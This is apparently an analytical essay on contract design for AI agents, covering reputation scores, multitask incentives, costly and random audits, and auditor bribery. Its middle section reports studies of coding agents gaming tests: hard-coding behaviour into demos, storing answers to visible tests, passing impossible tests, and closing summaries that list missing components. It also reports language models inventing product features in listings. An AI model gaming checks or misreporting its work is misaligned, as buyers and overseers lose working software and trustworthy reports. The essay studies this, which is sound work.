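Copying also lets an agent take on many jobs at once. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, a 2025 paper, models such agents and treats this ability mainly as a way to build a reputation faster. But it also lets an agent exploit its reputation faster, by skimping on many jobs at once. A supplier with a δ of 0.9 has reason to skimp on every job as soon as it has more than nine times its usual number open at once.

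A reputation score misleads if it is attached to the wrong entity. *ARMS* (2025), a proposal for reputation scores in open-source software, distinguishes the model family, the deployed version, the agent or wrapper built around it, and the human or organisation that operates it. Fifty good reports under one name are weak evidence about the next if the operator has since switched to a cheaper model, and a new name may belong to an operator with a long record of fraud. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tests whether an agent keeps its declared identity when the underlying model changes, but explicitly does not address whether two runs belong to the same accountable party. That accountability matters more for keeping agreements. Reputation is usually best attached to the operator, because it receives the money and cannot be copied. Model versions need a separate record because they are a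 better guide to the quality of the next report.

### Language models with imperfect evidence

Experiments on repeated games usually show each language model exactly what the other did. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), for example, every action is public and there are at least 200 rounds. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) comes closer to the problem of observing compliance because it adds noise to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to represent agents that sometimes fail to carry out the move they chose.

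*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) describes work from 2021 in which Q-learning programs, an older type of learning program, kept prices high even though they could monitor each other only imperfectly. Their strategies were much like those of Green and Porter.

Language models may be too quick to punish. In *CoopEval*, they defected 80% to 100% of the time against players that had defected in the previous round. This would be reasonable if every recorded defection were real, but agents can misread each other's moves. If two agents never forgive and each misreads 5% of the other's moves, a misreading will end their cooperation after about ten rounds on average, even though neither has cheated. Models also seem to need more than a partner's reputation to cooperate. In *CoopEval*, repeated play with the same partner produced far more cooperation than information about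 a partner's track record did.

The chance of further rounds seems to affect how programs play. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes a study that varied this chance and the reward from cooperation. It found that the same economic factors govern cooperation in people and in algorithms, although algorithms cooperate less when cooperation is risky. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language-model pricing agents told to be patient settled 22% above the competitive price, while impatient ones priced competitively. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that high prices alone don't show that the threat of retaliation sustains them. Testing this requires making one agent cheat and seeing whether the other reacts.

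The most direct test of noisy reputation is a simulated marketplace in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), where language models wrote product listings. When competing for buyers, the models invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, despite instructions to be honest. The platform could not check the claims and had only complaints as evidence, some from misled buyers and some from satisfied buyers who complained by mistake.

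Cutting a seller's rating in proportion to complaints hurts honest sellers. If 5% of satisfied buyers complain, the penalty is half the complaint rate, and a rating regains a tenth of its gap from 5 stars each round, an honest seller settles at 3.75 stars. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore complaints up to roughly the rate that mistakes alone would produce, and penalise only the excess. They also penalise highly rated sellers more heavily, because buyers check trusted sellers less, so fewer of their lies lead to complaints. The platform has to guess how strong that effect is, since it never learns which buyers were misled.

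The penalty protected buyers by steering sales away from dishonest sellers, but it did not by itself make the models honest. Stating the rule in the prompt did not produce the intended self-correction. The models sharply reduced their invented claims only when, after their rating fell, they also received a short note telling them to reconsider what might have caused the fall. A control with notes at the same times showed that the extra reflection alone did not explain the change. Levin's condition assumes that a party connects a breach with the later loss of business, but these models made that connection only when prompted.

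## Meeting the measured target instead of the agreed purpose

So far the supplier has only had to decide whether to take care. But most jobs have several parts, and an enforcer can check some of them better than others. Suppose the buyer's file contains routine records that need only a quick pass and hard cases, such as two customers who share a name and an address. A program can count how many records the supplier has processed, but it has no way to verify that the supplier resolved the hard cases correctly.

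The supplier has ten hours to divide between raising the count and working on the hard cases. Its hosting company confirms that the supplier worked all ten, so the supplier gains nothing by stopping early, but the company can't see how the supplier spent them. If the supplier spends c hours on the count and h hours on the hard cases, the work is worth 4c + 2ch to the buyer. Each hour on the count adds 4, plus another 2 for every hour spent on the hard cases, because a mistake in a hard case spoils the routine records linked to it.

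| Hours on the count | Hours on hard cases | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 40 |
| 8 | 2 | 64 |
| 6 | 4 | 72 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 |
| 2 | 8 | 40 |

If the contract pays by the record, the supplier earns money only for hours spent increasing the record count, not for hours spent on the hard cases. It therefore spends all ten hours on the count, however low the rate, and the buyer gets work worth 40. Under a flat fee, the supplier earns the same however it spends its hours, so it has no financial reason to refuse an instruction to spend four of them on the hard cases. If it follows that instruction, the buyer gets work worth 72.

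### When a flat fee is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built the general model, partly to explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output. Home remodelling contracts, one of their examples, rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and a bonus would be easy to write. Commercial construction contracts often do. They argue that commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, while a homeowner who paid for speed would get less careful work.

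They prove that the homeowner's best contract pays nothing extra for speed, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. (They consider contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a rate on the measure.) With any positive rate, the builder puts all its attention into speed. With a negative rate, it puts none there. Only at zero is it willing to divide its time as the homeowner asks. The proof needs three conditions:

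- The builder can move attention freely between the tasks, so an hour on one costs it the same as an hour on the other.
- It will do some work without extra pay.
- The part that nobody can measure is essential, so the job is worthless without it.

The second condition is the hardest to meet with a self-interested program. Suppose each hour costs the supplier 1 in computing and nobody can confirm its hours. Under a flat fee, it would do as little as possible, which is why no flat fee could buy careful work in the original records job. A supplier trained to do what it is asked might still put in some hours. If it puts in six, the best split produces work worth 32, or 26 after computing costs. A rate on the count would get ten hours of routine work, worth 40, or 30 after costs. The flat fee is better only if the supplier would voluntarily put in about six and a half hours or more. If the third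 condition also held, the rate would be worse however few hours the supplier volunteered.

In less extreme cases, paying for one task draws away only part of the attention given to the other. For a supplier that is indifferent to risk and does some of both tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best rate reduces to

rate = v₁ − k × v₂,

where v₁ is the value of another hour on the measured task, v₂ is the value of another hour on the unmeasured one, and k is the time the supplier takes from the second for each hour it adds to the first. Suppose v₁ is 10 and v₂ is 16. If k is a half, the best rate is only 2, although the measured work is worth 10. If k is three quarters, the rate is −2, so the buyer should charge for the measured work. But if processing routine records makes the hard cases easier, k is negative. At −0.25, the best rate is 14, more than the measured work is worth by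 itself.

The buyer can also change the job instead of the pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that easily measured tasks should go to one worker, on strong incentives, and the rest to another. One supplier could process routine records at a price per record while a second handles the hard cases for a flat fee. Hiring a second program is easier than hiring a second employee, but someone has to sort the records first, and the supplier paid by the record would gain by treating hard cases as routine. Restrictions can also substitute for incentives, so a buyer that pays a flat fee for ten hours has good reason to forbid the supplier from serving other clients during that time.

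If the buyer can see how the supplier handled the hard cases, even if it cannot prove it, it can promise a discretionary bonus like the one described in the previous section. Baker and colleagues also consider letting the employer decide afterwards how much weight to give a provable measure. When this problem arises with human workers, employers usually leave out performance pay altogether. Prendergast (1999), a survey of incentives in firms, reports the prediction that jobs that give workers many opportunities to shift their effort will not have explicit performance pay.

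### A measure that responds to the wrong effort

The measure that follows the value of the work most closely from job to job can be the wrong one for a buyer to choose. Large files produce both more records and more value, so the record count may track value closely for reasons that have nothing to do with the supplier. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, finds that pay based on something other than the buyer's objective generally gives imperfect incentives, even to an agent that is indifferent to risk. The incentives depend on whether effort that raises the measure also raises the objective, in the same circumstances and in the same proportion.

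Suppose half the batches are messy and half are clean, and the supplier can tell which before it starts. Each unit of effort adds 4 to the value of a messy batch and 2 to the value of a clean one. e units of effort cost e²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. Ideally, the supplier would put 4 units into a messy batch and 2 into a clean one, for an average gain of 5 per batch after costs. The table compares three measures, with the supplier paid at the best rate for each.

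| Measure | Rise per unit of effort, messy batch | Rise per unit of effort, clean batch | Resulting effort, messy and clean | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records completed | 2 | 4 | 1.6 and 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Length of the report | 3 | 3 | 3 and 3 | 4.5 |
| Confirmed corrections | 2 | 1 | 4 and 2 | 5 |

Paying for completed records draws the most effort to the batches where effort is least useful. Changing the rate can't fix this problem, because it scales effort on both kinds of batch in the same proportion. Extra effort raises confirmed corrections only half as much as it raises value, but that ratio is the same for both kinds of batch, so a higher rate per correction makes up for the weaker response.

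These figures are based on the assumption that effort is the only way to raise each measure. Once the buyer pays for length, the supplier can pad the report, and length no longer reflects useful effort.

### Passing the tests without doing the job

The best evidence on how current agents behave comes from software, because automated tests are a natural, verifiable proxy for working code. AI researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well on such a measure without achieving its purpose. The agents in these studies were not paid, but passing the tests signaled that their work was finished, and this seems to have influenced them much as a fee would.

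Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, come closest to the multitask problem. They asked two versions of GitHub's coding agent, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a library, a package of code that other programs can reuse. They scored the result with 222 tests of its behaviour. Such tests have to run on a demonstration program that uses the library, so they can show that the demonstration works but not that the library does. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run the tests as they worked and see which ones failed, but could not see the tests' code.

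| | Tests unavailable (6 runs) | Tests available (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed, out of 222 | 148 to 189 | 221 or 222 in 11 runs, 161 in the other |
| Runs with part of the library unused or missing | 0 | 7 |

In those seven runs, the agents had built some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration. The researchers confirmed this by disabling parts of the library. With the library's resizing code disabled, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed in one of these runs, but 12 failed in a run where the demonstration actually used the library. In the run that scored 161, the agent never ran the tests, and its library was intact.

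Half of the runs with supplied tests included a warning that the tests were an aid and not the goal. GPT-5.5 neglected the library in all three runs without the warning and in two of the three with it. Claude neglected it in two of the three runs without the warning and in none with it. Even when Claude kept the library intact, it dropped another good practice. It wrote 10 or 11 tests of its own in each of the three runs without supplied tests, but none in the six runs with them.

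The study covers only 18 runs of one task, so it can't establish how common this is. Access to the tests also helped a lot, since the agents without it missed between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. A buyer of this library would have to choose between a sound but incomplete library and a polished demonstration with little substance.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks, with 30 programming projects from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The agent can see tests that check each feature separately, while hidden tests combine the same features in ways the specification already requires. Nearly every agent passed nearly all of the visible tests, but hidden scores varied widely. The gap tended to grow with the size of the task. The gap's 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, although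 size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Gaming explains only part of that gap. Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits among the programs they inspected. More often, a program's features worked separately but failed when combined, which may mean that the agent was not good enough. This is why one program in a database task passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

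The clearest exploit came from a task to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The agent produced a set of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler. A market that awards work by test score would likewise select suppliers who game the tests, even if most suppliers were honest.

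Adding visible tests did not reliably narrow the gap. In the database task, tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9, but in the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points.

### Whether capability makes it worse

A more capable supplier can find more ways to satisfy the literal wording of a term, including ways the buyer never thought to exclude. It may also understand the term's purpose better, but that helps only if it gives the purpose some weight. The supplier with ten hours could know exactly what the hard cases are worth to the buyer and still ignore them if its pay depended on the count.

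Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an AI agent that puts a weight of λ on what the evaluation rewards and 1 − λ on what its principal wants. They prove that whenever λ is above zero, the agent puts too little effort into anything the evaluation misses. The size of the effect depends heavily on λ. For example, an agent might have ten hours to split between two equally valuable tasks, where the value of each grows with the square root of the hours spent on it. The ideal split is five and five. If the evaluation measures only one task and rewards it at its true value, the unmeasured task gets two hours with λ at 0.5 and about four and a half with λ at 0.1. The paper calls the distortion inevitable, but at low values of λ it may be too small to matter.

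Wang and Huang also argue that tools make the problem worse, because every pair of tools can interact. If every pair does, an agent with 5 tools has 15 aspects of quality to check (5 tools and 10 pairs), and an agent with 20 tools has 210. A buyer that runs three checks per tool covers all 15 aspects for the first agent but only 29% of the 210 for the second. This assumes that each aspect needs its own check. One test of the finished work can exercise many combinations at once, as the hidden tests in SpecBench do, so coverage could fall much more slowly. The paper's further claim that agents above some threshold of capability will start to corrupt the evaluation itself is a conjecture.

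The evidence on capability is mixed, partly because studies measure different things. Stronger models had smaller gaps in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but a stronger model is also more likely to succeed honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) rules out honest success by changing the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification. Agents were told to follow the specification, so any pass broke the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on real software projects when one test had a wrong expected answer, but only 2.9% of short programming problems altered in the same way. More capable models generally cheated more often on the software projects, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

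*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) repeated the short problems with three newer Claude models. The mid-sized Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, compared with 2.8% for the larger Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for the smaller Haiku 5.5. Training therefore seems to matter at least as much as capability. The models rarely said that a task looked like a test, though the record does not include their private reasoning.

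Cheating can also make capability hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test suite has over 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR counts exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids as cheating. It detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same agent software.

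| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The same runs give estimates that differ more than twentyfold, depending only on how METR treats the passes it considers illegitimate. An enforcer that pays for passed tests must decide how to treat such passes on every job, and a simple program will always treat them as the last row does. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post, but the finding reflects poorly on OpenAI. METR adds that if later models appear to misbehave much less, they may only have become better at avoiding detection.

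Wording had large effects in both studies of impossible tasks. Zhong and colleagues report that stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on short problems with contradictory tests. On the software projects, an option to stop and flag the task for a person cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%, but the same option did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Ghosh added single sentences to Sonnet 5.5's instructions on 60 tasks. Its cheating fell from 22 tasks to 8 when the sentence announced an AI reviewer, to 6 when it announced a human reviewer, and to 1 when it forbade the practice. Honest passes on the original tasks did not fall.

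A buyer can copy these measures into a contract with almost no effort. But a supplier that would lose its fee by reporting an impossible term has a reason to stay silent, which these models did not have. The contract should therefore provide some payment for a justified report that the term cannot be met.

It should also ask how the supplier met the term. In Ghosh's study, agents disclosed what they had done in all 55 cheating runs when asked for a final report, but Sonnet and Opus volunteered it in none of 52. Such answers are useful, but they aren't proof. Ma and colleagues found agents whose closing summaries listed library components that were missing from the code or that the demonstration never used.

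### Contracts that start with the right condition

Suppose the enforcer in the Harvest experiment could count apples but not see where they were picked, so the contract taxed every apple and not just those from sparse patches. The tax would discourage picking in dense patches, where it does little harm, as much as in sparse ones. A high enough tax might save the orchard, but it would leave much of the crop unpicked. The Cleanup contract pays agents to remove pollution, which is safe only while they cannot add any. Otherwise, they could collect payments by dirtying the river and cleaning it again.

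The same responsiveness that made the original contracts work would lead an agent to take all ten hours away from the hard cases if the contract's condition were wrong. The near-optimal results of Christoffersen and colleagues therefore carry over to real contracts only where the enforcer can verify a measure that responds to effort as the true objective does. A vaguer term might come closer to the purpose, but someone would have to interpret it. To test this, researchers could rerun the same domains with an imperfect count in place of the hand-written condition, try several payment rates including zero, and score the agents on their original rewards. The multitask model predicts that a rate of zero would produce the highest scores in some domains.

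## Checking compliance when checks cost something

An enforcer that distrusts a measure can pay for an audit of the underlying facts. Because audits cost money, the parties have to agree in advance when to audit and what the penalty for a bad finding will be. The classic model of this problem deals with reported income, which is easier to check than how an agent works.

### A loan with an audit on default

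Suppose the supplier borrows from another agent to buy computing time and then sells what it produces. Its income is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 100, and only the supplier sees it. The lender can pay 5 for an audit that reveals the income exactly. The lender will lend only if it gets back 30 on average after paying for audits.

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked what contract two such parties would agree to. The "state" in his title is a fact that one party knows and the other can check only at a cost, in this case the income. He wanted to explain why so many real contracts ignore some differences in outcomes. For example, a bond issued by a firm pays a fixed amount however well the firm does, and many insurance policies don't cover small losses.

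His main results cover schemes without randomness, in which the borrower's report alone settles whether an audit takes place. The argument has three steps:

1. All reports that escape an audit must lead to the same repayment. If the supplier owed 30 after one of them and 50 after another, it would always make the report that costs it 30.
2. After an audit, the supplier cannot owe more than this fixed repayment, or it would pay the fixed amount to avoid the audit.
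3. Every audit uses up 5. The more the lender collects from suppliers it audits, the lower it can set the fixed repayment, and the fewer suppliers will fail to meet it.

The best such contract is therefore a fixed repayment, with an audit only if the supplier defaults, after which the lender takes whatever it finds. This is an ordinary loan, and Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, also find it optimal. (Townsend's borrower dislikes risk, so his version can leave it something after a default.)

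In this case the repayment is 40, which the lender receives 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, it collects 20 on average and pays 5 for the audit, leaving 15. Its average net return is therefore 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 15 = 30. Two other contracts that also give the lender 30 leave the supplier with less.

| Contract | How often the lender audits | Average audit cost | Supplier keeps on average |
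|---|---|---|---|
| Repay 40, or lose everything | 40% | 2 | 18 |
| Repay 60, or lose half of income | 60% | 3 | 17 |
| Pay 70% of income | 100% | 5 | 15 |

The last contract shares risk most evenly, but it requires an audit every time, because any lower report would mean a lower payment.

### Why random audits do better

Townsend also shows that a random scheme can beat the best non-random one, and he admits that this weakens his main result. If a supplier would lose a great deal if caught lying, auditing it with a probability below one is enough to keep it honest, and the parties save the cost of the audits they skip.

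Auditing at random does not help if the lender leaves the rest of the loan unchanged. Suppose it kept the repayment at 40 and audited only half of all defaults. A supplier that earned 41 would keep 1 by repaying. If it claimed to have earned nothing, it would keep 41 half the time, or 20.5 on average, even if it lost everything when caught. A bond of 40 would give the supplier enough to lose, but a supplier with 40 to spare might not need the loan. Without a bond, the repayment has to vary with the earnings the supplier reports.

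*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) works out the best auditing scheme for a principal that collects money from an agent whose wealth it does not know. For each level of wealth the agent might report, the principal sets a payment, a probability of an audit, and a final payment if the audit confirms the report. No agent can be made to pay more than it has, and an agent caught lying loses everything. In the paper's example, half of all agents have wealth of 1, a quarter have 2 and a quarter have 3, and an audit costs 1. The best scheme is as follows.

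| Reported wealth | Payment | Chance of an audit | Final payment if an audit confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0% | No audit |

An agent with 3 keeps 0.8 if it tells the truth. If it claims to have 1, it keeps 2 with probability 0.4, or 0.8 on average. Claiming 2 also leaves it with 0.8, so it has no reason to lie. The scheme raises 1.1 per agent after audit costs, while no scheme without randomness raises more than 1.

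Two features of this example hold generally in their model. Audits become less likely as reported wealth rises, and the highest report never triggers one. If an audit confirms an agent's report, the agent never pays more than it would have paid without the audit, and it often gets a rebate. In the table, an honest agent with 2 gets all its money back. The high payment discourages richer agents from copying its report, and the rebate, which a liar cannot collect, compensates the agent for that payment. In *Disputes, Debt and Equity*, Duncan and Nolan (2017) credit Border and Sobel, and Mookherjee and Png (1989), with confirming Townsend's conjecture about random audits.

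The principal audits low reports here because agents gain by understating what they have, but high reports need checking when agents gain by overstating. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) gives a numerical example with three possible reports in which the best scheme never audits the lowest. In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) study a principal that hands out a good and can audit only some of the agents who want it. Their best scheme also audits at random among selected reports, and it distorts how much agents receive so that they gain less from lying.

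### Auditing the records job

A supplier with a low income has done nothing wrong, and its report gives the lender a reason to check. In the records job, the buyer needs to verify how carefully the supplier chose to work. Every supplier will claim to have worked carefully, so the claim doesn't help the buyer decide whom to audit. Audits here are also meant to change how suppliers choose to work, whereas Townsend takes income as given and contrasts his model with others in which output depends on what the agent does. An action is also over by the time anyone audits it, so the auditor has to rely on whatever records it left.

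Suppose an audit costs 10 and shows without error whether the supplier skimped. The contract pays a fee F on delivery and takes a bond B in advance. With probability p the buyer audits, and a supplier that skimped then loses both. Skimping saves the supplier 15, so the contract deters it if

p × (F + B) ≥ 15.

The fee has to be at least 20 to cover the cost of care. With no bond, p must then be 0.75. The buyer pays 20 to the supplier and an average of 7.50 for audits, and keeps 62.50, which is more than the 55 it gets from skimped work at a flat fee. A higher fee would make audits rarer but would cost the buyer more overall. At a fee of 30, p falls to 0.5, which saves 2.50 in audits but adds 10 in fees. Proof of care on every job was worth 15 to the buyer, but because it needs proof on only three-quarters of jobs on average, it could pay up to 20 for each audit.

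A bond of 130 saves more, lowering p to 0.1 and leaving the buyer with 69. The buyer would keep 70 if the enforcer could see every action at no cost, so a large bond with rare audits recovers nearly everything lost to hidden action. Border and Sobel trace this logic to work by Becker and Stigler on crime, in which very large penalties allow very rare enforcement. They exclude such penalties from their own model, partly because the law often rules them out. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, larger penalties also reduce the optimal audit rates. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) treats the chance of detection and the size of the penalty as separate instruments, and concludes that the audit rate should be tuned rather than maximised.

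The buyer can do just as well with a much smaller bond if it audits only after bad results. If it audits every bad result, a skimping supplier loses F + B with probability 0.4, its chance of a bad result, so F + B must be at least 37.50, which requires a bond of only 17.50. Careful suppliers produce one bad result in ten, so the average audit cost is again 1 and the buyer again keeps 69. Without a bond, auditing every bad result would not be enough, because a skimping supplier's expected loss would be only 0.4 × 20 = 8. The buyer would also have to audit about 58% of good results, which would leave it 63.75.

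If the enforcer can establish the result, the buyer could skip the audit and take the bond after every bad report, as in the section on hidden actions. With a supplier that counts losses double, the buyer would then keep 66.85. With an audit, the buyer keeps 69, because the audit clears a supplier that complied but had bad luck. The audit also works if nobody can prove that the result was bad, because the buyer only has to be dissatisfied enough to ask for it.

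### Audits that make mistakes

Now suppose the audit condemns 5% of careful suppliers and clears 20% of those that skimped. There is no bond, and the penalty is the loss of the fee. As with the error-prone enforcer in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two error rates together weaken the penalty, here by a quarter, so deterrence requires

0.75 × p × F ≥ 15, or p × F ≥ 20.

A careful supplier loses 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average to false alarms, so the fee has to rise to 21. The audit probability is then 20/21, or about 0.95. The buyer gets back the fees that condemned suppliers lose, so it still pays suppliers 20 on average. It also pays about 9.50 for audits, which leaves it about 60.50. The errors cost the buyer only 2, but they raise the audit rate from three jobs in four to nearly every job.

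Because the contract works, every supplier is careful. About one job in 21 still ends with a finding of breach, always against a supplier that complied. The enforcer therefore has to penalise parties it knows to be innocent, as with the suspensions that followed bad luck in repeated dealings.

A record of breaches can also be misleading. If all suppliers face this contract, those with a finding against them are no worse than the rest. A reputation system that lowered their scores would add a second undeserved penalty.

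A bond of 130 would cut the audit rate to about 13% and leave the buyer about 68.70. A careful supplier would still lose an average of 1 per job to false alarms, but it would lose 151 on one job in 151 instead of 21 on one job in 21. Many owners would mind the larger, rarer loss, though a supplier that cares only about averages would not.

Duncan and Nolan study this problem for a borrower that dislikes risk. They find that auditing any report with certainty is wasteful if audits are perfect, as Border and Sobel's results suggest. If audits can be wrong, the best contract has smaller penalties and tends to make audits certain wherever it uses them. More frequent audits allow smaller penalties, so each mistake hurts the borrower less. The resulting contract resembles Townsend's ordinary loan, but for a different reason.

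Large bonds and occasional checks suit markets where compliance is a clear-cut fact, such as whether a file matches a hash. Moderate bonds and frequent audits are probably better for questions an auditor will sometimes get wrong, such as whether the supplier took care.

### An audit that nobody wants to pay for

So far the buyer has always audited as often as it promised. But once the supplier has finished the job, an audit can no longer affect the supplier's work. If the contract has made every supplier careful, an error-free audit will find no carelessness, and the buyer would be paying 10 to learn what it already knows. In Border and Sobel's model, the principal has even less reason to audit, because it must pay a rebate when the audit confirms an honest report.

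A supplier can foresee this. Suppose the fee is 20, there is no bond, and the buyer decides whether to audit after delivery. If suppliers never skimped, the buyer would never audit, and then they would all skimp. If they always skimped, the buyer would always audit, so in equilibrium both sides randomise. An audit costs 10 and recovers the fee if the supplier skimped, so the buyer will randomise only if exactly half the jobs are skimped. The average report is then worth 75 and the buyer keeps 55, the same as if it paid a flat 5 for skimped work and never audited.

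A bond makes the buyer's threat more credible if the buyer receives it. The table assumes that the buyer does, and that a buyer using random audits chooses before learning the result.

| Scheme | Buyer keeps if bound to its audit plan | Buyer keeps if free to choose | Jobs skimped if free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits, no bond | 62.50 | 55 | 50% |
| Random audits, bond of 130 | 69 | 68 | 7% |
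| Audits after bad results, bond just above 17.50 | 69 | 67.50 | 8% |

Auditing after bad results remains worthwhile even when few suppliers skimp, because a bad result makes it more likely that the supplier skimped. If only one supplier in twelve skimps, more than a quarter of bad results still come from skimped work, which is enough to justify paying 10 for an audit when 37.50 is at stake.

Lacker (1989), in *Limited Commitment and Costly Enforcement*, bases his theory on the assumption that nobody can commit to calling the enforcer. He shows that, even when both parties see everything, a promise is credible only if it leaves the party that made it with at least as much as enforcement costs. Otherwise the other party would have to cover part of that cost and would rather do nothing. By the same logic, on a job with a fee of 5 and no bond, no buyer would call an enforcer that charges 10,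 however blatant the breach.

When the lender cannot see the income, Lacker finds that the audited party pays for the audit, the reverse of Border and Sobel's rebates. The best contract without randomness is again an ordinary loan. The commitment problem is minor for loans because the lender usually collects at least as much as the audit costs. In the loan of 40, the lender spends 5 on the audit after a default and collects 20 on average.

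Border and Sobel offer two suggestions for a principal that cannot make its promises believable. In one of their examples, bandits demanding tribute from a village could swear an oath to a strong and vindictive god or set up a bureaucracy with incentives of its own. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, analyse something close to the second idea. They show that a government that hands its tax audits to a manager whose pay depends only on publicly observable totals can do as well as if it could commit fully. Tying the government itself to the same totals does not achieve this.

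Two AI agents can let a program decide whether to audit. The buyer deposits money for audits at signing, and after delivery the program draws a random number and hires the auditor if the number is low enough. Neither party can then skip the audit to save money. Townsend imagined an urn, trusted by both parties, serving the same purpose. The supplier must not be able to predict the draw, or it would take care only on the jobs due for an audit. Being able to delegate the decision this way looks like one of the clearest advantages software agents have over people, since the program needs no information about the work.

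### The auditor's own incentives

A program can force an audit to take place but cannot make the auditor look hard. *Audit the Auditors* (2026) models an auditor that decides how much effort to put in. A stakeholder sometimes checks the auditor's work and penalises it for a missed problem. If β is the chance that the auditor finds a problem when there is one, its best choice is

β = (chance of a problem) × (chance of a check) × L/k,

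where L is the penalty for a miss and k measures the cost of effort. If one job in ten has a problem, the stakeholder checks half the time and L/k is 10, the auditor finds half of the problems.

The paper compares a stakeholder that commits to a rate of checking with one that decides later. Raising L/k makes the auditor respond more strongly to checks, so a stakeholder that has committed checks more, while one that decides later checks less.

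The formula also creates a difficulty for the records job that does not arise in the paper's setting. If the contract deters all skimping, the chance of a problem is zero, and so is the auditor's effort. Suppliers would then have no reason to be careful. An operator could avoid this by mixing in jobs with faults it has planted, which would give the auditor something to find and the operator a record for measuring the auditor's performance.

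Larger bonds increase the bribe a supplier would be willing to pay. With a fee of 20 and a bond of 130, a supplier caught skimping would pay the auditor up to 150 for a clean report. If the bribe has a one in ten chance of being exposed, the auditor must stand to lose at least 1,500 to be deterred from taking it. With a bond of 17.50 and audits after bad results, the largest bribe is 37.50 and the required loss falls to 375. The buyer keeps 69 either way, so the smaller bond is better wherever auditors might take bribes.

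*Restricted competition as a reward for public service. The case of auditors* explains one way to give auditors something to lose. Governments limit entry to the profession, which gives licensed auditors excess profits, and threaten to revoke their licences if they misbehave. At a profit of 2 per audit, an auditor would need to expect 750 more audits to have 1,500 at stake. A newly created judge model with no history and no accountable owner has nothing at stake.

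Bribery weakens deterrence but does not end it, because a supplier that skimps must still pay the bribe. If the supplier and the auditor split the 150 evenly, the supplier pays 75, and auditing 20% of jobs instead of 10% restores the incentive to be careful. Extortion does more harm because an auditor can collect the same 75 from careful suppliers by threatening them with a false finding, which removes their financial incentive to be careful.

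Letting the buyer keep forfeited bonds makes its threat to audit credible, but also gives it a reason to want a finding of breach. Under the draft standard ERC-8183, the buyer also picks the evaluator, and the buyer should not have both powers. If a program decides when to audit, the bond no longer has to motivate the buyer to audit, and the program can destroy a forfeited bond or send it to someone else.

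### Audits without bonds or fines

Some agents share resources that an operator allocates without charge, such as one company's computing cluster. In *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025) ask whether audits can keep these agents honest when the only penalty is exclusion.

In each of T rounds, K agents report how much they value a single resource, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a planner gives it to one of them. The planner can then audit the winner to learn the winner's true value, but cannot take the resource back. The planner knows nothing in advance about how the agents' values vary. The researchers measure the value lost through misallocation and the number of audits.

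The paper's simple scheme audits every winner with the same probability p and permanently excludes any agent that misreported. An agent that exaggerates gains at most 1 and, with probability p, loses all future use of the resource. It therefore stays honest as long as that future use is worth more than 1/p. The total loss is at most K(K − 1)/p, and the scheme uses pT audits.

A fixed rate wastes audits early on, when agents have a long future to protect, and is too low near the end, when they have little. The improved scheme, called AdaAudit, audits the winner with probability

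4(1 + K²) / ((T − t) × q × c),

or with certainty if this exceeds 1. Here T − t is the number of rounds left, q is an estimate of how often this agent wins, and c is a minimum value that at least one agent always places on the resource. The audit rate rises as the end approaches, and it is higher for agents that seldom win and so have less to lose.

The estimate of q comes from the agents' own reports, which they could distort. AdaAudit therefore publishes each estimate and lets any agent flag it as biased. The researchers prove that flagging biased estimates is in the agents' interest.

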